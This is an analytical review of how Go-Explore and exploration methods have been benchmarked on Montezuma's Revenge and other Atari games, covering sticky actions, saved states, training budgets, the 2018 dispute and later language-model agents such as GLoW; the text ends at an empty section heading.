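The objection to the test is reasonable. Go-Explore's networks had lost 45% and 85% of their scores when sticky actions first appeared, and the researchers found in preliminary work that removing sticky actions made Montezuma's Revenge much easier for a later version of their algorithm. They had also applied the rule in 2018, when readers told them of two papers with scores above zero on Pitfall. They kept their claim to be first because both papers had tested agents in a fully deterministic game.

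However, the rule applies only to the test. Agent57 learned by playing, without saved states, whereas Go-Explore's search depended on them. The frame counts also favour Go-Explore because they omit the frames it skipped by loading saved states. The researchers defend this by arguing that anyone using Go-Explore in practice would have a simulator that can save its state. That is fair for simulated tasks, but Go-Explore's 30 billion frames are a poor measure of how much experience it would need elsewhere. In 2019, replaying the routes instead of loading saved states would have multiplied the frames needed to finish level 1 by about 50, and a factor anywhere near that would put Go-Explore well above Agent57's 100 billion.

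Go-Explore therefore had easier training than Agent57 but a harder test. On Montezuma's Revenge, it would probably still outscore Agent57 under the same test conditions, because it scored nearly five times as much on the harder test. Agent57's lead on the four games it won might shrink or disappear under sticky actions.

### Record claims in 2025 and 2026

Two papers from 2026 claim the best results on Montezuma's Revenge, each under different conditions. In *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*, Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) claim the record by a wide margin among methods without domain knowledge on Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall and Venture. Their method has the same two phases as Go-Explore, but its search needs neither cells nor a deterministic game. A group of players, 32 in some experiments, takes short bursts of random actions from saved states. Any player that dies restarts from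 the position of the surviving player with the most points, or, if several are tied, the one in the least familiar state. If they all die, they return to a random earlier point. The backward algorithm then trains a network on the routes the search found.

This record depends on loading saved states in both phases. The comparison excludes Go-Explore's score of 1,731,645 because Go-Explore used domain knowledge to reach it.

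Lintunen and Machado (2026) make the other claim in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*. Machado had led the work that recommended sticky actions. Their agent, Wayfarer, learns reusable skills, such as crossing a room, and chooses among them as if each were a single action. They report the best results on ten difficult games among agents that learn from a single stream of experience, with some of the largest gains on Montezuma's Revenge. Such an agent plays one continuous series of games. It can't return directly to a saved room or practise on hundreds of copies of the game at once, so a record score in this group might be low compared with one from a method that can.

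Mismatched comparisons also persist. *TopoExplore* (2026) runs a new search method and Go-Explore with identical settings and sticky actions off, so comparing the two is fair. Its RND agents, however, run with sticky actions at the usual 25%, so comparing either method with them repeats the problem of 2018.

Training budgets can mislead just as badly. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes a new exploration bonus that earned points on Montezuma's Revenge within 20 million steps, while RND needed 50 million. The paper's own version of Never Give Up, the algorithm on which Agent57 is based, earned nothing in 50 million steps. Even at four frames a step, that is 200 million frames, less than 1% of the 35 billion used for the original. The score of zero shows that Never Give Up learns slowly, but not how well it eventually plays.

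### What a paper must report

For a reader to compare two scores on Montezuma's Revenge, both papers need to state:

- The randomness in the test, including the rate of sticky actions and whether no-op starts came on top of them.
- The randomness in each phase of training, since a method can search without it and add it later.
- Whether the agent or the search ever loaded a saved state, and in which phases.
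- Any game-specific facts the researchers supplied, and whether these guided the search, the choice of demonstrations or the final network.
- The time limit for each game, whether losing a life ended it, and any corrections to the emulator.
- The average over all training runs, with the number of runs and the spread between them. A best run belongs in a separate column with its own time limit.
- How the researchers chose the network they tested, and whether the reported score comes from fresh games played after that choice.
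- The total number of game frames, including every search that supplied a demonstration and every search that failed, with an estimate of the frames that saved states made unnecessary.

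## Whether training may use determinism and saved states

Reporting every condition helps readers compare results fairly, but it doesn't settle which conditions a benchmark should allow. Go-Explore's developers and critics soon agreed that a trained network should face randomness during testing, but they disagreed about whether training could use determinism and saved states. The critics thought that searching a deterministic game from saved states removed much of the difficulty that Montezuma's Revenge was meant to pose, while the developers thought that anyone with a simulator should take advantage of it.

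### The dispute from November 2018 to January 2019

Lehman and colleagues announced Go-Explore on 26 November 2018 without a paper. They openly described their use of saved states and presented determinism as an advantage because it let them solve an easier version of the task first and add randomness later. They also suggested that a trained policy could replace saved states where randomness was unavoidable. But they said in the title that Go-Explore had solved the game, and their charts compared its scores with those of algorithms that had never loaded a saved state.

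Irpan objected to publishing such striking results before readers could check the details. He also thought it wrong to compare scores from no-op starts with RND's scores under sticky actions, though he expected retraining to fix this easily. He cared much more about the use of saved states in both phases of training. He cited experiments by Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues on simulated robots, in which starting from a wider range of states helped more than almost any change to the algorithm or the network. A method that chooses its own starting states therefore has a large advantage over one that always begins in the first room.

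Others made similar objections online. One said that researchers had introduced sticky actions specifically to stop algorithms from exploiting determinism. Joost Huizinga, one of Go-Explore's developers, replied that sticky actions were meant to keep the final networks from overfitting to a deterministic game, and that his team also wanted robust networks. Machado and colleagues had recommended sticky actions for training as well as testing, which gives the critic some support, but they wanted to expose agents that could only repeat memorised actions, which gives Huizinga some too.

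On 3 December, Lehman and colleagues added a note to the announcement. They accepted some of the criticism and rejected the rest:

| Issue | What they conceded | What they maintained |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness in the test | Tests should include it, and sticky actions add much more of it than no-op starts | No-op starts were the usual convention, and their networks beat the previous record under either test |
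| Randomness in training | Some tasks have no simulator, so the algorithm must face randomness while it learns | Where a simulator exists, researchers may make it deterministic for training |
| The record | RND held it on the version that requires randomness in training, which they had not tried | Go-Explore held it on the version that requires randomness only in the test |

The Go-Explore researchers proposed separate benchmarks for algorithms that may train in a deterministic environment and for those that must train with randomness. They said they believed Go-Explore could handle randomness in training if it learned a policy for returning to cells, and that they were already testing this.

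On 12 December the researchers added the scores of networks retrained with sticky actions, and repeated that the record applied only to the version of the benchmark with randomness in testing but not in training. The full paper followed in January 2019 with the same restriction. It also included the disputed practice among the method's three principles, which was to solve a simulated environment by any available means, including making it deterministic, and then make the solution robust. The researchers did not change the title of the announcement.

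### What the benchmark is for

Go-Explore's developers base their argument on what people want from a trained policy. In Lehman and colleagues' example, a rescue team needs a robot that reliably finds survivors after a disaster, and doesn't care whether the robot's early training was deterministic. Current learning algorithms need enormous amounts of experience and can take unsafe actions while they learn, so the developers expected most applications to train in simulators for the foreseeable future. Programmers can make nearly any simulator deterministic and have it save and reload its state. The developers saw no reason to avoid using these features if they make an otherwise unsolvable task solvable and the final policy copes with randomness.

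Irpan replied that benchmarks serve different purposes, and placed them along a spectrum. At one end are chess, Go and self-driving cars. People regard these as solved once a program reaches human level, and few complain if it relies on special features of the task. At the other end are small problems such as MountainCar, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get up a hill. A program that knows how the car moves can solve this immediately, but researchers use MountainCar to test whether a learning algorithm can succeed without that knowledge, so using it would defeat the purpose of the test.

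Irpan put most reinforcement learning benchmarks nearer to MountainCar. Researchers deliberately ignore convenient facts about them so that their algorithms will also work in future environments that lack such facts. An algorithm that needs saved states or determinism won't work in several of those environments. He thought Go-Explore had solved a version of Montezuma's Revenge, but not the one he had wanted solved. He blamed the benchmark, because it allowed a solution that would not work on the more interesting problems it resembled. He had also considered whether his expectations were at fault, since some people had probably also been disappointed when carefully designed tree search beat humans at chess.

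Irpan's view is closer to the original purpose of the ALE, which was to encourage general agents that did not depend on game-specific information. But the developers can reasonably answer that hardly anyone needs a program that plays Montezuma's Revenge, so a high score matters mainly for what it suggests about other tasks. If those tasks come with simulators that can save their state, forbidding saved states makes the benchmark less like them. Much of the disagreement depends on how many important tasks have such a simulator, and on how closely it matches reality.

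### Robots trained in simulation

Common practice in robotics supports the developers. Engineers usually train a robot's policy in simulation before running it on a real machine, partly because real robots are slow and can damage themselves or their surroundings. Engineers who already depend on a simulator need little more to save its state.

Irpan nevertheless doubted that physics simulators were very deterministic, that policies would transfer well to real robots, and that the method would improve on standard control theory. The first doubt is the least serious, because Go-Explore can load a saved state even if the simulator then behaves slightly differently each time. It used saved states successfully with a simulated robot arm.

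Transfer to a real robot is a bigger problem. In the later Atari experiments, the researchers used sticky actions in both robustification and testing, so the networks were trained with the same kind of disturbance they were tested on. An engineer can't arrange this for a real robot, because nobody knows exactly how it differs from the simulated one. If real objects are always more slippery than the simulated ones, training with small random disturbances may never expose the network to the right amount of friction.

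Such a mismatch greatly lowered the scores of Go-Explore's first networks, which were tested with sticky actions but had not been trained with them. Retraining recovered much of the loss, but only because the researchers knew which disturbance to add.

To help policies transfer to the real world, Lehman and colleagues pointed to existing techniques such as domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's properties during training in the hope that the range includes the real values. Any policy trained in simulation may need this help, not just one trained with Go-Explore. But a thorough search may be especially likely to exploit a simulator's errors, as Go-Explore's did with the treasure-room bug. For example, a physics simulator might wrongly let a gripper hold an object at an impossible angle. If a route depended on that error, robustification in the same simulator might not reveal the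 problem.

The robot-arm experiment took place entirely in simulation, so it did not test transfer. It also compared Go-Explore only with other learning algorithms, so it did not address Irpan's doubt about standard control theory.

### Planners with the same access

Even if saved states are a fair tool, RND may be a poor baseline for a method that uses them. Huizinga defended the choice in the online debate, arguing that an algorithm able to learn under randomness can also run in a deterministic game, so its score is a valid baseline for the easier version. This is true, but beating that score shows only that Go-Explore outperformed algorithms that made no use of the simulator. One critic argued that if other researchers had considered saved states fair, someone would already have built a stronger method that used them.

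The developers answered that people had already tried programs that could save and reload the game. UCT scored zero and Fractal Monte Carlo scored 5,600. These results rule out the simplest version of the criticism, that any program with this ability would succeed.

Another participant in the debate described stronger results from his 2016 bachelor's thesis, which added game-specific rules to Iterated Width, a planner that discards states containing nothing new. Iterated Width had scored 540 points in 2015. His version normally did not explore the same position in the same room twice, and it penalised opening some doors because it otherwise wasted keys. It scored 14,900 points, which he described as the maximum possible without finishing the first level.

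That score is higher than RND's average two years later, so the record among learning algorithms understated what a program could do with saved states and some knowledge of the game. But it comes from only one run, and Go-Explore's search went further, finishing the first level in more than half of its runs even without domain knowledge. The thesis result also supports the explanation Go-Explore's developers gave for their success, because the planner had to remember where it had been to follow its rule against exploring a position twice, and Go-Explore's archive keeps a similar record.

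Memory matters so much because the number of action sequences grows exponentially with their length. An Atari agent has up to 18 actions, so there are up to 18ᵈ sequences of *d* decisions. For ten decisions, or two-thirds of a second of play, that is about 3.6 trillion sequences. UCT samples only some of these, so it can easily miss a distant reward. An archive grows with the number of distinct places. If the cells divide a game into 10,000 places, the archive never holds more than 10,000 routes, however many action sequences connect them.

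### What saved states make learnable

Saved states help most when an agent needs many attempts at a place it rarely reaches. Suppose it reaches a ledge in a fraction *p* of its games and must choose between two jumps, which succeed 60% and 50% of the time. If it tries each jump 200 times, the better one will come out ahead about 98% of the time. With a saved state at the ledge, this takes 400 short attempts. Without one, it takes about 400/*p* games, which is 400,000 if the agent reaches the ledge once in a thousand games and about 444 if it reaches it 90% of the time.

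Restoring the saved state therefore reduces the number of attempts by a factor of 1/*p*, which is large for an agent that explores by chance and small for one that has learned to return to that state reliably.

Saved states have another use that applies only in stochastic environments. Without them, an agent in a complicated game almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so if it survives a jump, it can't tell whether the jump was safe or lucky unless it assumes that similar states behave alike. With a saved state, it can repeat the jump from the identical position under fresh randomness. If a jump works only half the time, the chance that it succeeds ten times in a row is about one in a thousand.

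Go-Explore's original search could not run this check, because in a deterministic game every repetition has the same result. Determinism is separate from the use of saved states, and it hid the role of luck. One online critic gave the example of a poker program that always plays with the same random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events. The program sees the same cards each time, so it can learn which hands win without learning to play. Huizinga accepted that reliable play would be impossible where some states occur only under certain seeds. He suggested running the search with several seeds to gather examples from different situations, but he did not think poker was a good task for Go-Explore.

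The supplement to *First return, then explore* develops this suggestion as an idea for future work. The search would run many times with different seeds, and routes that pass through the same cells in the same order would count as one solution. The program could then estimate how often each solution works while still loading saved states. This would address Irpan's worry about routes that succeed only in a deterministic game, such as his archer's shot at the tiny bullseye.

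### Learning to return under randomness

Irpan had predicted that using sticky actions throughout training would lead to a qualitatively different algorithm. He said a solution that also gave up control over the starting state would be worth paying attention to. The version of Go-Explore that the Uber researchers trained under randomness in 2020 met both conditions. They call it *policy-based Go-Explore* because it returns to a cell by following a trained policy instead of restoring a saved state.

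Each attempt begins at the normal start of the game. The program chooses a cell from the archive, favouring cells where the agent has spent little time, and guides the network there one cell at a time along the best known route. It merges consecutive repeats of a cell, so waiting in one place does not count as several goals.

An agent can get stuck on the way if its network has become too confident in the wrong action. The program deals with this by making the agent's choices more random the longer it is overdue. If the stored route took 40 actions to get from one cell to the next, extra randomness begins after 40 actions. The network gives each action a preference score, which the program normally converts directly into a probability. When the agent is *x* actions overdue, the program first divides the scores by

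*e* = 1 + (0.01*x*)²

Suppose the network is choosing between two actions and would normally pick one of them 98% of the time. When the agent is 100 actions overdue, *e* is 2 and that figure falls to about 88%, and at 200 actions overdue, *e* is 5 and the figure is about 69%. The agent therefore explores more where it is failing and stays predictable on the parts of the route it already knows, which helps to prevent derailment.

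After reaching the chosen cell, the agent explores. Half the time it takes random actions, as in the original search. Otherwise the program gives the network a series of goals, replacing each one when the agent reaches it or after 100 steps without success. About a third of these goals are cells next to the agent's current position, including some that are not yet in the archive. The rest are cells already in the archive, and the agent may find new cells on the way.

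At first, the agent rarely gets past a difficult obstacle, because it usually has to do so by luck. To learn more from these successes, the program runs 256 copies of the agent and has 16 of them replay stored routes instead of playing. From these replays, the network learns to repeat the actions that led to more reward than it had predicted.

By the end of training, exploring with the network had discovered more than four times as many cells as random action on both Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. The two methods were almost equal at the beginning, which suggests that the advantage came from skills the network learned during training. Even returning to known cells turned up about twice as many new cells as random actions did. Irpan was therefore right to expect a rather different algorithm, though the new one kept the archive and the principle of returning before exploring.

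### What the policy-based scores settle

With domain knowledge, policy-based Go-Explore averaged 97,728 points on Montezuma's Revenge after 12 billion frames and 20,093 on Pitfall after 10 billion, over ten runs on each game. *First return, then explore* concludes that Go-Explore's performance is not due only to its ability to restore saved states. The scores support this conclusion and the belief that the researchers had stated in December 2018.

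Guo, Choi and colleagues (2019) independently reached a similar design in *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards*. Their method also stores the best route to each of many places and trains a network to follow those routes without loading saved states. They describe it as, in general, an extension of Go-Explore. The network receives a sequence of upcoming places instead of only the next one, and it explores with random actions after reaching the last one. The method gradually shifts from rarely visited places to the highest-scoring ones, while policy-based Go-Explore keeps exploring until training ends.

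*First return, then explore* compares the two methods after 3.2 billion frames. Policy-based Go-Explore scored about 18,000 points higher on Montezuma's Revenge and 6,000 higher on Pitfall, even though only it faced sticky actions. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods used slightly different cells on Pitfall and differed in many smaller settings. Still, two teams found that an agent can store routes, learn to return along them and make progress on both games without restoring saved states.

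It is harder to say how much saved states contributed to Go-Explore's earlier scores. On Montezuma's Revenge, the version that searched from saved states had a best average score about 18 times that of the policy-based version, but the two scores measure different things. The researchers tested the policy-based agent by sending it to the highest-scoring cell in its archive, so its score depended on how far the search had got. The saved-state version's robustified networks could keep playing through repeated levels until the time limit. The policy-based score was also still rising when training stopped.

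Comparing the policy-based version with an agent that used an exploration bonus is more informative about the archive. Guo and colleagues had tested such an agent, with a count-based bonus and domain knowledge, and it scored about an eighth as much. Neither agent loaded saved states, and the one with the bonus was tested without sticky actions. Most of the difference in score probably comes from remembering places and returning to them, although the agents also differed in their training and other details.

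The researchers did not publish a policy-based result without domain knowledge, so the scores do not show whether the method can learn under randomness from the screen alone. The cells matter more here than in the original search because they also serve as the network's goals. With domain knowledge, a goal such as a position in a particular room keeps its meaning throughout training. Shrunken screens would probably make worse goals, because they can change when an enemy moves. The 2020 program that chose their size also revised its choice during the search, which would change the meaning of the network's goals.

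The experiments also covered only two games and one mild form of randomness. Sticky actions delay an agent's choices by a fraction of a second but leave the rooms, keys and ladders in place, so a stored chain of cells remains a good guide in every attempt. In a game that rearranged its rooms each time, the same chain might be useless, however well the network had learned to follow it.

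## Whether success on one game predicts success on others

Success on Montezuma's Revenge mostly did not predict how well exploration bonuses would explore in other games, as it should have if the game was a good test of exploration. Go-Explore's success carried over better, but it beat human players by much more on Montezuma's Revenge than on the other sparse-reward games, and its results depended heavily on how it divided each game into cells.

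### Exploration bonuses on 60 Atari games

*On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment* (Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2021) compared four exploration bonuses across 60 Atari games. A shorter workshop version, *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, appeared in 2019. Neither version tested Go-Explore.

Earlier papers had combined each new bonus with a different learning algorithm, training budget and test, and any of these could explain a higher score. Taïga and colleagues attached every bonus to the same agent, Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN. They trained it for 200 million frames per game, used sticky actions in both training and testing, and averaged five runs.

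Two of the bonuses were pseudo-counts based on different statistical models of the screen, called CTS and PixelCNN. The third was RND, and the fourth was the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), which rewards an agent when it fails to predict the consequences of its own actions. For comparison, the researchers also tested two agents without a bonus. One took random actions at a rate that fell from 100% to 1% over the first million frames. The other used NoisyNets, which adds random noise to the network's weights to vary the agent's choices.

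The table gives average scores after 200 million frames. The first seven games are the ones Bellemare and colleagues classed in 2016 as hard to explore because of sparse rewards. The last four are easy to explore.

| Game | Random actions | RND | CTS | PixelCNN | ICM | NoisyNets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 4,652 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| Freeway | 33.6 | 33.7 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.6 | 33.9 |
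| Gravitar | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,338 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
| Pitfall | −5.3 | −1.8 | −6.5 | −11.4 | −35.9 | −15.7 |
| Private Eye | 26,039 | 19,422 | 5,277 | 12,211 | 26,364 | 4,340 |
| Solaris | 1,793 | 1,684 | 1,623 | 1,252 | 1,470 | 3,025 |
| Venture | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,537 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| Asterix | 17,337 | 18,773 | 14,856 | 19,092 | 17,287 | 42,993 |
| Beam Rider | 5,791 | 6,416 | 5,434 | 4,604 | 6,499 | 6,016 |
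| Seaquest | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 11,186 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
| Space Invaders | 4,172 | 3,232 | 2,229 | 4,218 | 4,936 | 9,719 |

On Montezuma's Revenge, every bonus beat random exploration, and three scored about six times as much. Taïga and colleagues judged the bonuses to be no better than random exploration on five of the other six hard games, and clearly worse on the sixth, Gravitar. Bellemare and colleagues had classed these games as hard because DQN did badly on them when it explored at random. With a stronger learning algorithm, random exploration did much better on several of them.

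Private Eye fits this description less well, since its scores range from 4,340 to 26,364. But the ranking of the methods changed during training. Halfway through, PixelCNN led with 26,765 points and random actions had 12,285, but by the end they had roughly swapped places. Five runs are too few to rank methods on a game like this.

Across all 60 games, RND outscored random actions on 25, PixelCNN on 24, ICM on 22 and CTS on 18. Many of the differences are tiny, so the counts for RND, PixelCNN and ICM are close to what one would expect if the bonuses made little difference overall. If CTS had no effect, however, it would win on 18 or fewer games less than 1% of the time. Some losses were severe. RND scored 2,675 on Chopper Command, where random actions scored 12,578, and CTS scored zero on Elevator Action, where random actions scored 75,946.

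NoisyNets beat random actions on 44 of the 60 games, although it had the second-lowest score on Montezuma's Revenge. Taïga and colleagues concluded that performance on Montezuma's Revenge was anticorrelated with performance on the wider set, but six methods are weak evidence for that. RND is an exception, since it scored highest on Montezuma's Revenge and also won on slightly more games than any other bonus. It is safer to conclude that the ranking on Montezuma's Revenge predicted the ranking on other games poorly.

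### How tuning on one game can mislead

Taïga and colleagues first followed the usual practice of choosing each bonus's settings on Montezuma's Revenge and then using them on every other game. The most important setting is β, which scales the bonus *i* before the agent adds it to the game's reward *e* to give the total reward *r* = *e* + β*i*.

Suppose an agent in an easy game can either repeat a familiar way of scoring, which earns 10 points and a bonus of 1, or explore new areas, which earns 7 points and a bonus of 5. If β is the weight on the bonus, the agent will explore when 7 + 5β > 10 + β, or β > 0.75. In Montezuma's Revenge, both choices earn no points until the agent reaches the first key, so any positive β makes the agent explore. A researcher who tunes only on Montezuma's Revenge could choose β = 2 and never see that it lowers the agent's score in the easy game from 10 points to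 7.

Taïga and colleagues tried about 50 combinations of settings each for RND and ICM and kept the ones that scored best on Montezuma's Revenge. They did not tune the agents without a bonus this way. Scores on this game vary widely between runs, so the winning combinations may also owe part of their lead to luck, which won't carry over to other games.

To find out how much this mattered, the researchers tuned CTS and RND again on five other games: Pong, Asterix, Seaquest, Q\*bert and Breakout. The best scale for CTS fell to a fifth of its earlier value, and its lead over random actions on Seaquest rose from 120% to 140%. But neither bonus improved on easy games outside those five. Both still did much better than random actions on Montezuma's Revenge.

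The second search gave RND the same scale as the first. Tuning on Montezuma's Revenge had therefore not made its bonus too large, and its mediocre results on other games need another explanation. Researchers had spent two years developing bonuses with this game in mind, so the designs may fit it unusually well, which adjusting β would not correct.

Different tasks may also call for different kinds of exploration. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (2023) compared RND, whose bonus fades over the whole of training, with E3B, whose bonus depends only on what the agent has seen in the current episode. RND did well on Montezuma's Revenge, where E3B did badly, but E3B did best in Habitat, a simulator in which agents explore buildings. E3B probably failed on Montezuma's Revenge because its bonus resets with every game, so the agent keeps earning a bonus for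 the first few rooms. Multiplying the two bonuses worked nearly as well as RND on Montezuma's Revenge, and in Habitat it worked better than RND but not as well as E3B.

### Limits of the bonus comparison

Two features of the study probably lowered the bonuses' scores. Training lasted 200 million frames, about a tenth of what RND's developers had used. The study also took only the bonus from RND, leaving out other techniques its developers had found important. These differences may explain why RND averaged only 5,199 points on Montezuma's Revenge in this study, compared with 11,347 in its developers' own experiments.

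Taïga and colleagues partly addressed the first limit by extending training to one billion frames on the hard games and the original tuning games. The extra training raised scores on the easy games, but scores on the hard ones mostly levelled off or fell. Only RND kept improving on Montezuma's Revenge. The researchers suggest that a bonus can collapse once the agent stops finding anything new. They also acknowledge that settings chosen for the longer runs would probably have done better.

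The choice of Rainbow also affects the result, because Rainbow stores its past experience and trains more often on the parts it predicted badly. If it finds a rare reward once, it can train on that moment many times, so a bonus that sends it back is less necessary. In the study, these bonuses added little to a strong agent, but they may still help a weaker one.

Later results also suggest that the learning algorithm accounts for much of the score on Montezuma's Revenge. DreamerV2, the agent in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), learns a model of the game and practises inside it. It has no special exploration method, yet it matched Rainbow with ICM on Montezuma's Revenge. To get this result, however, its developers reduced the weight the agent gave to distant rewards, and did so only for this game.

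Bonuses can succeed on a wider range of games when used in a different agent. *Unlocking the Power of Representations in Long-term Novelty-based Exploration* (2023) introduced a bonus called RECODE, and agents using it scored above human level on all eight games in the paper's hard-exploration set. The tests used no-op starts without sticky actions, so the scores are not directly comparable with those of Taïga and colleagues, but they are good evidence that a bonus can help with more than one hard game.

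### Go-Explore on other Atari games

In *First return, then explore*, the search chose its cell size automatically, so the Uber researchers could run the same search on 55 games without domain knowledge. Its routes beat the average human score in all of them. In 84% of the games, the routes also beat the best scores from learning algorithms, but that comparison favours Go-Explore because its routes only had to work in a deterministic game. Private Eye needed 15 billion frames of search instead of the usual two billion, and the result was less than 1% above the human average. In some games with frequent rewards, the search did much worse than learning algorithms. For example, it scored 19,200 points in the shooting game Phoenix, while the best learning algorithm had scored 148,840.

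Networks were trained for 11 games, and with sticky actions they scored above the human average in all of them. The next table compares their scores on the seven hard games with the best results from the study by Taïga and colleagues.

| Game | Best Rainbow agent | Go-Explore | Average human | Go-Explore relative to human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 5,199 | 43,791 | 4,753 | 9.2 times |
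| Gravitar | 1,999 | 7,588 | 3,351 | 2.3 times |
| Venture | 1,646 | 2,281 | 1,187 | 1.9 times |
| Solaris | 3,025 | 19,671 | 12,326 | 1.6 times |
| Private Eye | 26,364 | 95,756 | 69,571 | 1.4 times |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 34 | 30 | 1.1 times |
| Pitfall | −1.8 | 6,954 | 6,463 | 1.1 times |

Go-Explore used at least 150 times as many frames as the Rainbow agents, and its searches loaded saved states, so the table does not compare the methods fairly. It still shows that Go-Explore's success extended well beyond one game. On Solaris and Private Eye, where no bonus clearly improved on random actions, Go-Explore scored several times as much as any Rainbow agent.

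Its large margin on Montezuma's Revenge was less representative. Go-Explore scored 9.2 times the human average there, but only 1.1 to 2.3 times on the other six games. These ratios are only a rough guide, because games award points differently and Freeway has a maximum score of about 34. Among the other four games with trained networks, two had even higher ratios, with Go-Explore scoring 75 times the human average on Berzerk and 118 times on Centipede.

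### Pitfall and the choice of cells

Pitfall is the clearest case where Go-Explore's success on Montezuma's Revenge did not carry over. *Go-Explore* (2019) tested the search on Pitfall without domain knowledge, using the settings from Montezuma's Revenge. The search found about 22 of the 255 rooms and no rewards.

The researchers attributed Go-Explore's poor result on Pitfall to its cells, the shrunken screen images it uses to tell places apart. Pitfall's rooms already look similar, and shrinking the screen makes them look even more alike. If a new room shrinks to the same image as an earlier one, Go-Explore treats them as the same place and keeps only one of the two routes. With no rewards to collect, it usually keeps the shorter route, which leads to the earlier room, so the search cannot continue from the new one.

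Finer cells helped a little. With 16 levels of brightness instead of 8, the search reached up to 30 rooms before it ran out of memory. Cells based on the room number and the character's position solved the problem, because two rooms with different numbers can never share a cell. With this domain knowledge, the search found all 255 rooms, and its routes scored 70,264 points on average.

The 2020 version of Go-Explore, which chose cells automatically, also overcame the complete failure on Pitfall. Without domain knowledge, its search averaged 6,945 points, and the trained networks scored about the same. The earlier failure therefore came from one way of grouping screens, not from the whole method. But networks trained on routes found with domain knowledge scored about 15 times as much, so a designer who knows which differences between states matter can still give Go-Explore a large advantage.

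### The robot arm

The Uber researchers also tested Go-Explore outside Atari, on a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a specified shelf. Two of the four shelves were behind latched doors. All 200 searches, 50 for each shelf, found a way to do this. PPO, the learning algorithm used in robustification, found no reward in a billion frames on its own, or in two billion with a count-based exploration bonus.

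The paper's 99% success rate is the share of training runs that produced a reliable policy, not how often a single policy succeeds at placing objects. The two are easy to confuse because one caption refers to 99% of "trials".

The arm's cells used domain knowledge taken directly from the simulator. They recorded the gripper's rough position, whether it was touching or grasping the object, whether the object was on the target shelf and, where relevant, the positions of the door and latch. These facts distinguish most stages of the task. They cannot by themselves explain Go-Explore's advantage, because the agent with the bonus used the same cells to calculate its counts.

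However, that agent had to start every attempt from the beginning, while Go-Explore could load a saved state with the object already in the gripper, so the experiment does not show how much of the advantage came from the archive and how much from saved states. Policy-based Go-Explore could have helped separate the two effects, but the researchers tested it only on Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall. All of Go-Explore's other results, on Atari and on the robot arm, depended on loading saved states during the search.

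### Later methods and language models

Later researchers have kept Go-Explore's basic idea of remembering promising places and returning to them before exploring, but have changed almost everything else, including what the method stores, how it returns to those places and what it does when it arrives.

| Method | What it remembers | How it returns | How it then explores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Explore, 2019 | The best route to each cell | Loads a saved state | Random actions |
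| Policy-based Go-Explore, 2020 | The best route to each cell | Follows a trained policy | Trained policy or random actions |
| XTX, 2022 | Promising past games | Imitates them with a trained network | A learning agent with a curiosity bonus |
| GLoW, 2025 | Known states and the five best games | Replays stored actions | A language model chooses actions |
| Mhammedi and Cohan's method, 2026 | The positions of a group of players | Loads a saved state | Random actions |

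XTX and GLoW play text adventures, in which the player reads a description of the surroundings and types commands such as "take sword". *Dual-Scale World Models for LLM Agents Towards Hard-Exploration Problems* (Kim and Hwang, 2025) introduced GLoW and tested it on ten games from the Jericho collection. These games are hard to explore because so many commands are possible. Zork I, for example, recognises 697 words and accepts commands of up to five words, which gives about 160 trillion combinations, nearly all meaningless. Jericho supplies a list of valid commands at each step, and all the methods compared could use it.

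GLoW uses a language model to analyse the five highest-scoring games so far and identify where they got stuck. The model estimates how many points each important state has led to and how many more it might lead to. It then picks a state from the archive, and the program replays the stored commands to get there. From that state, the model plays three attempts of up to 50 steps each, comparing them with one another and with the best earlier games. In one Zork I example, the player reaches a cellar but can't get past a troll. The model learns from its attempts that taking the sword is worthwhile, even though it earns no immediate points.

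A language model can therefore replace both the formula that chose cells and the random actions that followed. GLoW still depends on a deterministic game because it returns to states by replaying actions. It has no robustification phase, and its reported score is the average of the highest scores reached in each of three runs. That score is therefore more comparable to the results of Go-Explore's search than to those of Go-Explore's trained networks.

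Kim and Hwang's results also show roughly how much the archive contributes. They tested ReAct, a standard method in which a language model reasons before each action, and Intelligent Go-Explore, which adds an archive and lets the model choose where to resume. The archive raised the average score from 11 to 71 on Deephome and from 113 to 317 on Detective. On Zork I, the score fell slightly, from 48 to 44, and on two games it did not change. The two methods used slightly different model settings, and the averages come from only three runs, but the contrast is large. Testing only Deephome or only Zork I would therefore have given a misleading picture of the archive's value.

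GLoW scored 73 on Zork I, more than the other language-model agents but less than XTX's 103. XTX used 800,000 steps in the game, while GLoW had a budget of 1,000. That budget appears to leave out replayed commands, since Kim and Hwang assign all 1,000 steps to exploration in their calculation. Counting the replayed commands would probably still leave GLoW's total far below XTX's. If GLoW replayed 200 commands before each of 20 attempts, its total would rise to 5,000 steps, and XTX would still have used 160 times as many.

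GLoW also began with knowledge that XTX lacked, because its language model, GPT-4.1 mini, was trained on large amounts of text. That text may have included walkthroughs of games as old and famous as Zork. The model had evidently not memorised a full solution, because none of the agents came close to Zork I's maximum of 350 points. Even so, some of GLoW's efficiency may come from training text about such games rather than from the way it explores.

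Choosing settings raises the same difficulty as tuning on Montezuma's Revenge. Kim and Hwang chose the number of attempts per state by comparing results on six of the ten games. GLoW beat every other language-model agent on all six, but on only one of the remaining four. Tuning may have contributed to this difference. But those four are also the games that Jericho's creators rated easiest, with moderate puzzles and frequent rewards, so better exploration had less room to raise scores.

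## Unseen games and counted actions: tests that stored routes do not pass

Testing with sticky actions cannot reveal that a method fits only one map, because the rooms, keys and doors of Montezuma's Revenge stay the same. Benchmark designers can also test agents on unseen levels or games, and count every exploratory action against the agent.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games released in March 2026, uses both unseen games and counted actions. Its games are as deterministic as Atari's, and a program that replays stored solutions gets full marks on the public games but would have nothing to replay on the hidden ones. By December 2026, the best models scored close to 100% on hidden games too, provided they could keep their reasoning from one move to the next.

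### Levels outside the training set

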